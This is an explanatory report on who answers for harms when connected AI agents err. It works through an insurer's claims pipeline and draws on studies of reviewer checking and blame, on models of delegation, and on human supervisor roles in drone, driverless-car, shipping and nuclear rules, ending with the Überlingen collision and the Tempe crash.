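Suppose the insurer's letter agent must report whatever the assessment agent decides. The intake agent can't guarantee against a wrongful refusal, because the assessment agent might refuse the claim even with the right date. The assessment agent can guarantee against one by establishing the date of loss before it decides. Under this definition, only the assessment agent is responsible, whereas under the earliest-error rule, the intake agent is. The insurer could achieve 2-oversight by adding a reviewer who can block any refusal.

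This guarantee is weaker than it may seem because it concerns only how many agents could have prevented a harm, not how likely they were to do so or what they knew. If the assessment agent and the reviewer both rely on the same wrong date, two agents are responsible, but the customer still gets the letter.

Other definitions of responsibility lead to different results. One assigns it to whoever removed the last chance of a good outcome, which would make factory 2 responsible for choosing C after factory 1 had chosen A. When agents take turns, at most one can do this, so 2-oversight is impossible under this definition. Another considers effort. If three people vote unanimously by secret ballot to kill a cat, none could have saved it alone, but each is responsible for not voting to spare it. Mohsen and Naumov don't use this definition because it suits only agents that act once and at the same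 time.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. Sometimes nobody can find out who did what. In other cases the facts are clear, but no single person did enough to bear the blame.

Better logs help when facts are missing, and redistributing control can help when no single contribution is decisive. The underpaid claim is what Mohsen and Naumov call a responsibility gap, because even if one agent deducts nothing, the other two can still deduct too much. The insurer can close the gap by having a payment system block any payment more than 5% below the full amount. But this requires someone to recognise the possible harm in advance. The calculation also identifies an agent, but people must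 be the ones who answer for the harm.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) assign that duty to the principal who deploys the agent. They argue that intervening in every action would defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent, while reviewing overall patterns comes too late for harms that become apparent only as they accumulate. The principal should therefore set rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, then inspect what it did and refine the rules. Under what they call strict moral answerability, the principal has to answer for anything that goes wrong, even without being at fault, because the principal could have taken precautions earlier.

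This account is convincing for one principal with one agent, such as their example of a research leader whose agent handles her correspondence, but it doesn't cover agents that act jointly. At the insurer, it would leave no one accountable for the handoffs.

The same reasoning suggests that a supervisor who approves the field definitions and can block changes to any agent can fairly be asked to answer for the combined output, because that supervisor can take precautions. A supervisor who has the title but not those powers cannot, so the duty to answer belongs to whoever withheld them.

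### How tracing weakens across organisations

Tracing is easiest when one organisation governs every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers, based on the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared set of rules. In open environments, agents interact without any common authority.

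| Tier | Example | What the insurer can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The insurer's own three agents | Every handoff, if it keeps adequate logs |
| Federated governance | A repair platform where plumbers' agents send reports to insurers' agents | Its own steps, and whatever the platform requires others to record and share |
| Open environment | A customer's personal agent files a claim | What arrived and what its own agents did next |

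An agent that runs on a supplier's model can still fall under singular governance. In that case, Reid and colleagues regard the insurer and the supplier as jointly deploying one agent.

On the repair platform, a plumber's agent might report 3 July as the date of the visit, and the insurer's agent might mistake it for the date of the leak. Finding the mistake takes both the plumber's log, which shows what the date meant, and the insurer's log, which shows how its agent used it. To connect the logs, Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system and a common log that participants can check for tampering. Each company would also cryptographically sign the records of its own agents' actions. A signature shows that the company committed itself to a record, but the record could still be false. The platform's rules or the companies' contracts have to establish all this before anything goes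 wrong.

In an open environment, nobody can require other participants to keep records or identify themselves. An agent that has caused harm can return under a new identity. Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Technical standards for verifiable identities exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues such identities to agents. Companies that voluntarily adopt the standards can verify one another, but they still can't verify an agent whose owner hasn't adopted them.

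The insurer may be dealing with such agents without having planned to, since customers' AI assistants can submit claims through a web form meant for the customers themselves. If an assistant enters the wrong date of loss, the insurer's log will show its own agents correctly processing a false date. The insurer can't inspect the assistant's records, but before refusing the claim it can ask the customer when the pipe burst and keep the reply with the claim file.

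## How job titles and reporting lines change checking and blame

The insurer's logs can show that a claims handler approved a wrong refusal, but not why. Part of the reason may be how the insurer presents its AI agents. Some companies give agents a name, a job title and a manager, and list them on the organisation chart alongside staff.

### AI agents on the organisation chart

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart, and 31% said its leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate.

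Wiles and colleagues suspected that calling an AI system an employee affects how carefully people check its work. A manager who drafts a budget with an AI tool will probably regard any mistakes as their own, as they would with a spreadsheet. If an "AI employee" drafts it, the manager is reviewing someone else's work, and the mistakes seem to belong to whoever did it. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes an organisation with an agent called Kevin, where people respond to errors by asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" But nobody can dismiss Kevin or withhold a bonus, so a person still has to answer for the mistake.

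About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. The human resources managers all received the same job descriptions, and the finance managers all received the same budgets. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to be told that the documents came from an AI tool the manager had used, from an AI employee called ALEX-3, or from a human employee called Alex.

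They measured the quality of checking mainly by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged passages that really are errors) with recall (the share of errors that the manager flags):

*F1* = 2 × *precision* × *recall* / (*precision* + *recall*).

A manager who flags 10 passages, 7 of them correctly, in documents with 20 errors has a precision of 70%, a recall of 35% and an F1 score of about 0.47.

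Across all managers, the "AI employee" label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The average F1 score was 0.48 with the "AI tool" label, and the "AI employee" label changed it by less than 0.01.

The results were different among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts. In this table, the "AI employee" column adds the estimated effect of the label to the average for the "AI tool" group:

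| Managers with AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for a second review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |
| Accountability assigned to their team | 21% | 24% |

The share of errors caught fell by about 19%. Wiles and colleagues describe a 16% reduction in error-catching, but that figure is the fall in the F1 score, which also reflects false alarms. Managers who believed that a human employee had drafted the documents showed no comparable drop.

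Almost every manager asked for a second review when it was free, so the researchers also offered one that put reward tickets at stake. Managers who asked for it gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles describes the extra requests as managers "kicking it down the road".

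A more favourable interpretation is that many managers had good reason to ask for help, since they caught well under half of the errors on average. Managers checked less well under the "AI employee" label, but in the subgroup the label also made them about 17 percentage points more likely to decide correctly whether to ask for help, judged by how many errors they had caught.

The study didn't observe the second reviews, so it can't show whether the final documents were worse. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the errors the first one missed. With the "AI tool" label, the two reviews together would catch about 49% of errors (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.50 × 0.37). With the "AI employee" label, they would also catch about 49% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.72 × 0.37), but would need 44% more second reviews. If the second reviewer under that label also caught only 30%, the total would fall to 45%. An insurer whose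 one reviewer can check 112 claims a day could hardly do so many extra reviews.

### How strong the evidence is

If 23% of the 813 managers had AI agents on their charts, the subgroup contained only about 190 people, or just over 60 for each label. If the label affected these managers and the others equally, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 3% of the time for the F1 score and 0.4% for second reviews. The evidence for a difference in accountability is weaker, with figures of 6% for the share managers assigned to themselves and 7% for the share they assigned to the AI. Only the result for second reviews would remain significant under a common correction for testing four outcomes, which lowers the threshold from 5% to 1.25%.

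In a blog post with the same title as the study, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Heil (2026) adds that this split between managers was not the primary one the researchers had registered in advance. Researchers who can divide a sample in many ways will sometimes find a difference by chance. There is a reason for this split, though, since a manager who has never seen an AI agent on an org chart may not take the label seriously.

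Later accounts give similar figures. HCAMag reports a drop of about 16%, based on the July 2026 version, and Heil reports 17%, based on a later account of the work. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a notice of an article by some of the same researchers, gives 18% but doesn't mention that the effect appeared only in a subgroup, so a reader could easily conclude that it applied to managers in general. All these figures come from the same experiment, so their agreement doesn't make the result more certain.

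The three descriptions differed in more than the job title. Finance managers in the "AI tool" group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the budgets with it themselves. Those in the "AI employee" group read that ALEX-3 had reported to them for six months. Managers may have checked ALEX-3 less carefully because it seemed to have a record of good work. This explanation is less likely because the human Alex had also been on the team for six months, although the description called Alex a recent hire.

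The experiment also cannot show that putting agents on an organisation chart makes managers careless. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but the managers' organisations had decided whether to list agents. Those that did were larger, and their managers used AI more. Wiles and colleagues found that none of firm size, daily AI use or working in the technology industry reproduced the whole pattern. But in firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, the "AI employee" label also moved between five and six points of accountability from the manager to the AI without reducing accuracy, so the shift in blame may not depend on the chart.

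The evidence is strong enough to justify precautions that take little effort. On the approval screen, the insurer can describe the assessment agent as software and name the person who answers for the process. It shouldn't expect to catch a sixth more errors from this change alone.

The experiment also tested only one drafter at a time. If the insurer listed all three of its agents as staff on its organization chart, a handler might hold the intake agent responsible for the date, the assessment agent for the decision and the letter agent for the wording, and feel little responsibility themselves. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't measure it. A supervisor on such a chart might also have little control, since the "manager" of an agent in Microsoft's system can't stop it.

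### Answering for a decision the AI made

Staff also answer for AI decisions that they had no power to change. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half and took place at work, where the workers also demonstrated the system. The researchers then compared who made each decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who suffered the consequences when it went wrong. They found three roles:

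| Role of the AI | Where Lee and colleagues found it | What the worker has to do | What the worker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Diagnostic software for doctors | Make the final decision | Ways to verify the AI's suggestion |
| Arbiter | Software that approves or denies loans | Explain the decision to the customer | Reasons and alternatives to offer the customer |
| Manager | Scheduling, hiring and resource-allocation software | Follow the AI's directions or recommendations | Ways to inspect and contest the AI's patterns |

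One radiologist said of the assistant role that "the human is still the gold standard". A loan officer, by contrast, had to explain decisions that the software made. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes even though some or all of the authority to decide has moved to the AI.

Each role appeared in only one field, so the study can't separate the effect of the role from that of the profession. Doctors may have kept the final decision as much because of their training and legal duties as because of the software's design. The sample is also too small to show how common each role is. But the distinction is useful because an organisation that uses it has to compare what a worker is accountable for with what the worker can change.

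A person who works with several connected systems can face all three roles in one morning. At the insurer, the intake agent might help a handler by extracting dates, while the assessment agent refuses claims and leaves the handler to explain the refusals. A scheduling agent might also allow the handler only 30 seconds for each call. The handler's authority over the intake agent then helps little, because correcting a date doesn't reopen the decision and the schedule leaves no time to try.

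Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, studied experts who had to present AI decisions that they could not easily overrule. The three researchers had each spent years observing one organisation, and then compared their cases:

| Organisation | Who explained the decisions | To whom | Interviews and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large German bank | Loan consultants | Customers | 70 |
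| A plant-breeding company | Seed sorters | Supply chain managers | 23 |
| A global consumer goods company | Recruiters | Senior managers | 46 |

Losing the decision to the AI threatened these experts' authority, because they still needed clients to accept the result. They tried to rebuild that authority by explaining the AI's decisions. At the bank, they had a one-page summary of rules that approximated why the AI had rejected a loan. Explanations worked better when experts could learn what their clients needed and adapt to it. How the experts explained also depended on whether clients saw their expertise as unique. Experts who didn't adapt left clients with decisions they could neither understand nor endorse.

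This success should also worry the insurer, because Mayer and colleagues examined whether clients accepted decisions, and people can accept a wrong decision. A considerate handler who explains that cover ended on 30 June and that the record shows 3 July may persuade the customer with the burst pipe to give up a valid claim. A clumsier explanation might have led to a complaint that exposed the fault.

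The same conversation could also reveal the mistake, because the customer knows when the pipe burst. The handler therefore needs a way to use what the customer says to stop the refusal. Otherwise, the insurer is using the handler's skill to defend the agents' decision, while nobody acts on the information that would correct it.

### The moral crumple zone

The managers in Wiles and colleagues' subgroup assigned themselves less accountability when an "AI employee" had done the work. But *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that merely pairing an employee with AI can lead others to see that employee as the main person responsible, even when this is unwarranted. According to the paper, this is likely to matter most for harmful or contested decisions in areas such as lending, hiring or compliance.

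The two findings are compatible because they concern different judgements. Wiles and colleagues asked managers who was accountable for documents they had just reviewed, whereas the warning is about how responsible an employee appears after a decision has gone wrong. A claims handler could feel that the assessment agent is responsible for a refusal, check it lightly, and then find that everyone else holds the handler responsible.

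Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones* gives that name to people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming a person similarly protects the reputation of the technology, and of those who designed and deployed it, because the failure looks like an individual's mistake. Courts have convicted some human supervisors after accidents.

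Connected systems make this more likely, because the person closest to the harm may be far from its cause. The handler who approved the refusal is the last person to act before the letter goes out, and the log records the approval under the handler's name. The cause is a field definition two agents back that the handler has never seen. An investigator who asks only who approved the letter will blame the handler, and the insurer will keep refusing valid claims. A supervisor who has the title but not the powers can take the blame in the same way.

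Blame for an automated failure should depend on what the person could have known and done at the time. Suppose a handler had the customer's account on the screen, enough time to read it and the power to block the letter, but approved the letter unread. That handler had real control over the decision and was not a crumple zone. If an organisation never blamed its reviewers, they would have one less reason to read what they approve.

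### When checking less is rational

According to *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker without any bias may still check less than the employer wants. Careless reviewers, confusing job titles and tired staff are therefore not the only explanations for weak checking.

The worker in their model decides what share of tasks to give to an AI and how much effort to spend checking its output. Effort *s* runs from 0 to 1. If the worker finds a mistake, the worker does the task again by hand. The chance that a delegated task ends in a correct result is

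*a* + (1 − *a*) × *φ*(*s*) × *w*,

where *a* is the chance that the AI is right, *w* is the chance that the worker gets the task right by hand, and *φ*(*s*) is the chance that effort *s* exposes a mistake by the AI. More effort exposes more mistakes, but each further bit of effort adds less.

The conflict arises because the worker and the employer have different stakes. In the paper's standard example, the worker gains 8 units from a correct result and loses 6 from a wrong one, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. The effort counts in full against the worker's payoff and at 30% against the employer's, for example through pay. The AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%.

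Suppose that doing a task by hand costs the worker 2.5 units and a check with full effort costs 1. Two workers are equally good at the task, but at full effort one finds only 23% of the AI's mistakes and the other finds 67%. If each does what is best for themselves, the model gives these results:

| | Either worker by hand | Weak checker with AI | Strong checker with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking effort | None needed | 0 | 0.68 |
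| AI mistakes found | None to find | 0% | 58% |
| Correct results | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Value to the worker | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Value to the employer | 6.8 | 4.9 | 8.5 |

The weak checker gives every task to the AI and checks nothing. This saves the worker 2.5 units of work, and the worker loses only 1.4 units (0.10 × 14) from the 10-point drop in accuracy. The employer loses 2.6 units (0.10 × 26) from the same drop and saves only 0.75. The two workers were equally valuable to the employer before the AI arrived, but one is now more valuable and the other less.

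The change can also be sudden. If handing over a task saves a weak checker 1.3 units, less than the 1.4-unit loss, the worker would do every task by hand. If it saves 1.5 units, the same worker would hand over every task unchecked. Huang and colleagues conclude that accountability can fail without a gradual decline that a manager might notice.

A better AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In this example, even the strong checker stops checking once the AI is right more than about 94% of the time, because so few checks find a mistake. At 95%, the employer would still want the worker to put in an effort of 0.75, which would catch 60% of the remaining mistakes. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* similarly describes how the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. Some leaders might then rationally prefer a less reliable system that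 keeps people engaged.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model covers only one worker with one AI. It also leaves out motives that real handlers have, such as professional pride and sympathy for customers. But it clarifies which remedies could work at the insurer. If the handler sees only the record with the wrong date, more effort won't expose the mistake, so a harsher penalty for missed errors can't improve the check and can only drive the handler to assess claims by hand. Showing the handler the customer's own account makes effort worthwhile. If the handler can find the mistake but has no time to look, the insurer has to allow more time, or reward errors found as well as claims completed.

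### One named person or shared responsibility

Wiles and colleagues recommend pairing each agent with a person who is explicitly accountable for its work. Wiles told HCAMag that if an agent does something wrong, that person should be "the one who's held responsible for it". The main argument for naming one person is that people do less when they expect someone else to act.

Adding a second reviewer to the worked example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the strong checker learns that a colleague will catch and correct 60% of whatever the first check misses. If the strong checker kept working as before, the two would find 83% of the AI's mistakes. But the colleague would now catch many of the same mistakes anyway, which removes most of the benefit of the first check, so the strong checker's best choice is to cut effort from 0.68 to about 0.05. Together they then find only 63%,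 hardly more than the 58% that the strong checker found alone.

That calculation assumes that the first reviewer cares only about the final result. If the insurer also measures how many planted errors each reviewer finds, the first reviewer has a reason to keep looking. Shared checking can work as long as each person's part in it is visible.

One good argument against relying on a single named person is that the naming can be an empty formality. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* (2026) observes that many organisations responded to AI by writing policies, setting up committees and putting an executive's name next to "AI governance". It cites a Deloitte survey of more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders, in which 64% considered AI and decision-making very important to their success, but only 5% thought they were leading in it. Naming someone is more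 convincing if the organisation can point to times when that person stopped a launch or overruled a decision.

Naming the supervisor as the one person accountable also makes it easier for others to avoid blame. A department can then refuse the supervisor's request for an extra reviewer at little risk to itself. For this reason, the model job description makes the chief executive accountable for overruling the supervisor's refusal to launch.

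Giving each agent an owner, as Wiles and colleagues advise, would also leave nobody accountable for the handoffs between connected agents. The insurer needs to name someone accountable for the combined output, whether or not each agent has an owner.

The best arrangement is probably one person who answers for the whole process and several who answer for specific parts of it. The supervisor has to explain any wrong refusal to the board and see that someone repairs the fault. But the consequences should follow whoever had the power to prevent it. Several versions of the burst pipe case show how this would work inside the insurer, whatever a court might decide about liability:

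| What happened | Who should bear the consequences |
|---|---|
| The supervisor had the power to define the date field and never did | The supervisor |
| The supervisor asked for a new field, and the head of IT refused | The head of IT |
| The intake team changed the field without telling the supervisor | The head of the intake team |
| The handler had the customer's account, enough time and the power to block the letter, but didn't read the account | The handler, for that approval |
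| The handler saw only the record with the wrong date | Whoever decided what the approval screen would show |
| The insurer gave the handler 1,000 claims a day to approve | The manager who set the workload |

The insurer has to settle these divisions before an incident and record requests and refusals as they happen. Otherwise, the head of IT may remember the conversation differently after customers complain.

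Reporting also has to be safe. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* recommends channels for employees to report near misses without fear, and suggests treating responsibility as shared and using it to diagnose problems, not only to punish. If a handler can't report a wrong date without admitting that they approved similar letters all week, they may correct that one claim and keep quiet about the others.

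## Supervisor roles written into transport and nuclear rules

The insurer has to work out for itself who is accountable for what, but regulators of drones, driverless cars, ships and nuclear reactors have had to set this out in writing because one person can now be in charge of several automated machines. They disagree on whether the duties should fall on a named person or a company.

### Drones

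Part 108 is a planned set of rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. It would replace a system in which companies apply for waivers and exemptions, as DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) explains. The proposal, which the FAA published on 7 August 2025, divides oversight between two roles.

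Under an FAA proposal described in a white paper by Autonomy Global (2025), each company would have to designate an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety, compliance and adequate staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the flights and intervene when something goes wrong. Neither role would require a pilot's licence. Companies would train the people in both roles, and the Transportation Security Administration would vet them.

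The proposal relies on each drone's manufacturer to limit how many drones a coordinator may oversee, rather than setting a single figure. However, a company with the simpler of two kinds of approval could have at most 100 drones delivering packages at once, however many coordinators it employed.

At the insurer, the flight coordinator's counterpart is an agent's operator, and the operations supervisor is closer to the head of claims. The FAA's division of roles is useful because someone other than the coordinators has to ask whether they are trained well enough. But the operations supervisor works for the company that pays for the training, and may find it hard to call that training inadequate.

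Neither role is law yet. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* reopened the public consultation, but asked about right of way and how aircraft make their positions known electronically. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under federal review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final version may define the two roles differently.

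### Driverless cars in Germany

Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless cars in approved areas since 2021. Each car needs a *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor, who can deactivate it and approve particular manoeuvres. The government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), explains that international road-traffic agreements permit driverless cars only if a person can deactivate them, though that person may be far away. The supervisor must be a human being, not an institution, so that a company's internal organisation doesn't interfere with the duties.

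The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly. The car has to signal when a decision is needed and leave enough time to make it. If a traffic light is stuck on red, for example, the car stops, proposes a manoeuvre and sends data about the scene, and the supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. The supervisor also has to assess the car's reports on its condition and deactivate it immediately when it signals the need. If the car has stopped in what the law calls a minimal-risk state, the supervisor has to contact the passengers and make the scene safe.

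The law requires the car to deal with sudden hazards itself, without relying on a quick human reaction, and to stop if it reaches the limits of its abilities or loses its radio link. The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders, and if its software judges that the manoeuvre would endanger people, it must stop instead of carrying it out.

The qualifications are demanding. Under the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the transport ministry's regulation on permits and operation, a technical supervisor needs:

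- a degree or state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering
- the manufacturer's training for that vehicle
- a driving licence of the right class
- a record that shows reliability, including a police certificate and no more than three penalty points

Supervisors can use helpers if the vehicle's keeper (the person or company that runs it) agrees. Helpers need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade instead of a degree. They also need training from the manufacturer at least once a year. The training ends with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns.

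After a minimal-risk stop, the supervisor has to investigate why the car stopped and whether it needed to, and document the answer, before letting it continue. If a defect caused the stop, the car can't drive itself again until someone fixes it. These rules are stricter than the practice at many companies, where staff restart a failed program first and look for the cause later.

One person may supervise several cars as long as they can still perform their duties for each, but the law doesn't specify how many. Suppose 20 cars each need three minutes of help every two hours. They would take up half of the supervisor's time, and the fan-out formula would allow twice as many cars. Even so, nearly half the requests would arrive while the supervisor was busy with another car. The waiting cars would usually be standing still, so the delay would annoy passengers and block traffic more often than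 it endangered anyone.

A company that appoints a supervisor still has responsibilities as the keeper. A keeper who doesn't do the supervisor's job personally has to appoint a qualified person and provide suitable rooms and computer systems. According to the Bundestag bill, the keeper is normally also legally responsible for that person's mistakes. The keeper has to store data about each intervention, and the authorities can ask for the supervisor's name and proof of qualifications.

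*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that an injured person can claim against the vehicle's keeper without proving fault. The supervisor is liable only for breaching the duties of the role through negligence or intent and, unlike an ordinary driver, is not presumed to be at fault. This considerably protects people who fear being blamed for what a machine does.

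*Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from Bitkom, a German association of digital companies, asks the government to let a company or other legal person, not only an individual, be the technical supervisor. This would make it easier to cover shifts and run large fleets. It would also bring back the problem the government wanted to avoid, that nobody in particular might be ready when a car signalled for help. The existing rule on helpers already allows a team to share the work under one responsible person.

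These rules are in force, but experience with them is limited. The Federal Motor Transport Authority told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages in April 2026 that no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit for this level of automation. Companies were running test vehicles under separate permits, which require a technical supervisor on site and someone monitoring the vehicle at all times. The latest amendment, in the Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), changed the regulation's provisions on testing but not those on the supervisor's qualifications.

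### Driverless vehicles in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives comparable duties to an organisation. On journeys where nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to drive, the Act provides for a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. A separate organisation, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

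An operator must be of good repute, financially sound and capable of doing the job. The Act itself sets no qualifications for the staff who watch the screens and no limit on how many vehicles each may oversee, leaving such details to regulations and licence conditions. It does make individuals liable in one respect, as a person nominated by the company to answer for its safety information can be prosecuted if the company withholds or falsifies it.

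Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the licensing scheme depends on further regulations. The government has said it aims to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

If a self-driving car's request for help goes unanswered, a German investigator can start with a named engineer, whereas a British one would start with the company and its staffing. Naming an engineer makes it harder for every department to deny responsibility, but the engineer may have had too many cars to supervise. The British approach puts the duty on whoever decides how many people to employ, but each employee may assume that someone else is answering the call.

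### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, kept the traditional role of the master when it developed its code for autonomous ships. In 2023 a joint working group of IMO committees agreed that every such ship should have a human master, however automated it is. The master may be ashore, but must have the means to intervene when necessary. The master can change during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at any time. The principles do not specify how many ships one master may have.

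Training requirements are less settled because the international convention on seafarers' qualifications covers people who serve on board. The requirements for a master who works in an office ashore therefore depend largely on the country whose flag the ship flies.

Maritime law also protects a master's judgement. Under the main safety convention for ships, the owner and the company may not stop the master from taking a decision the master considers necessary for safety at sea. In the model job description, the claims supervisor's right to refuse a launch has a similar purpose. A master who works in the company's building, near the managers who want the cargo delivered, may need this protection more than a master on the ship's bridge.

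The IMO planned to adopt the code in voluntary form in May 2026 and to bring a mandatory version into force on 1 January 2032.

### Nuclear reactors

The clearest limit on how many machines a crew can supervise comes from nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a table of minimum staffing for nuclear plants, but it doesn't cover more than two reactors run from one control room. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors to stand side by side in one building, wanted to run 12 from one control room, so it had to show that a crew could do it.

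NuScale tested crews in a simulated control room with demanding situations, including trouble in several reactors at once. The NRC first accepted a minimum of six licensed operators for 12 reactors, and in 2021 it accepted a plan for three operators. The small crew is possible mainly because the reactors are designed to shut down and cool themselves, without anyone having to act, in the accidents that the plant has to withstand.

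Each operator of a US nuclear reactor needs a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test, part of it on a simulator, and licensed operators have to keep retraining. They can shut down the reactor, and in an emergency a senior operator can approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions if public safety requires it. The company licensed to run the plant remains responsible for running it safely.

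In May 2025 the NRC approved a more powerful version of the NuScale design with up to six reactors. No NuScale plant is operating in the United States, so the evidence for these crew sizes comes from simulators.

### The rules side by side

| | US drones | German cars | British vehicles | Ships | NuScale reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Operations supervisor and flight coordinators | Technical supervisor | Licensed operator | Master | Control-room crew |
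| Who may hold it | People the company designates | A qualified human being | An organisation with a licence | A human being, on board or ashore | People with a personal NRC licence |
| Training | From the company; no pilot's licence | Engineering qualification, manufacturer's course, driving licence | The Act sets none for staff | Largely up to the flag state if the master is ashore | Examination, operating test, regular retraining |
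| Powers | Supervisor: safety and training; coordinator: intervening in flights | Deactivate the car, clear manoeuvres | Detect and respond to problems | Intervene; take any decision needed for safety | Shut down reactors; depart from licence conditions in an emergency |
| Limit on machines | The manufacturer's limit for each coordinator | No number, but the supervisor must be able to do the job | None in the Act | No number | 12 for a crew of at least three |
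| Who has the duties | Mainly the company | The supervisor and the keeper | The company | The master and the company | The operators and the company |
| Status in December 2026 | Final rule under review | In force | Act passed, licensing scheme unfinished | Voluntary code planned for 2026, mandatory one for 2032 | NRC approval, no US plant running |

Most of these regulators don't set a fixed number of machines per supervisor, and instead ask whether the person can still do the job. That is sensible because the machines differ so much, but it lets a company keep adding cars one at a time until something goes wrong. The NRC's approach is safer because the company has to test the crew before it adds the machines.

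### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, was responsible for that airspace. Both aircraft carried TCAS, an automatic system that detects other aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

The controller noticed the danger late and told the passenger jet to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the jet's crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The controller couldn't see these instructions and repeated his own. The jet's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended, collided and crashed.

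Both sets of instructions were meant to keep the aircraft apart, and either could have worked if both crews had followed it. Germany's air accident investigators found in their 2004 report that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Nobody had made it clear enough to every crew which instruction came first. In the insurer's date fault, too, two parts each work but there is no agreement about how they fit together.

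The investigators also found that the controller was alone at two workstations because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice Skyguide's management had tolerated on quiet nights for years. Technicians were working on the system, so the visual collision warning on his screen was unavailable. The main telephone line was off for the same reason, and the backup line had failed. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens and tried to ring him, but couldn't get through.

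In September 2007 a Swiss court in Bülach convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three managers received suspended prison sentences of 12 months, and the fourth person convicted received a fine.

The controller was formally responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, but the people convicted were managers who controlled the conditions he worked in. They hadn't spoken to either crew, but they could have insisted on a second controller at the desk.

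This is weaker evidence for a general rule than it seems, because no court judged the controller. In February 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision, and who blamed the controller for giving the instruction, went to the controller's home and killed him.

In a 2006 civil case, a court in Konstanz held Germany liable to the Russian airline because Germany had never validly transferred control of its airspace to the Swiss company. Germany appealed, and the parties settled before a higher court ruled. An organisation that hands a task to a supplier may therefore remain responsible for it if the transfer was not legally valid.

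Aviation's rule-makers later made the priority explicit. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.

### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel and was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

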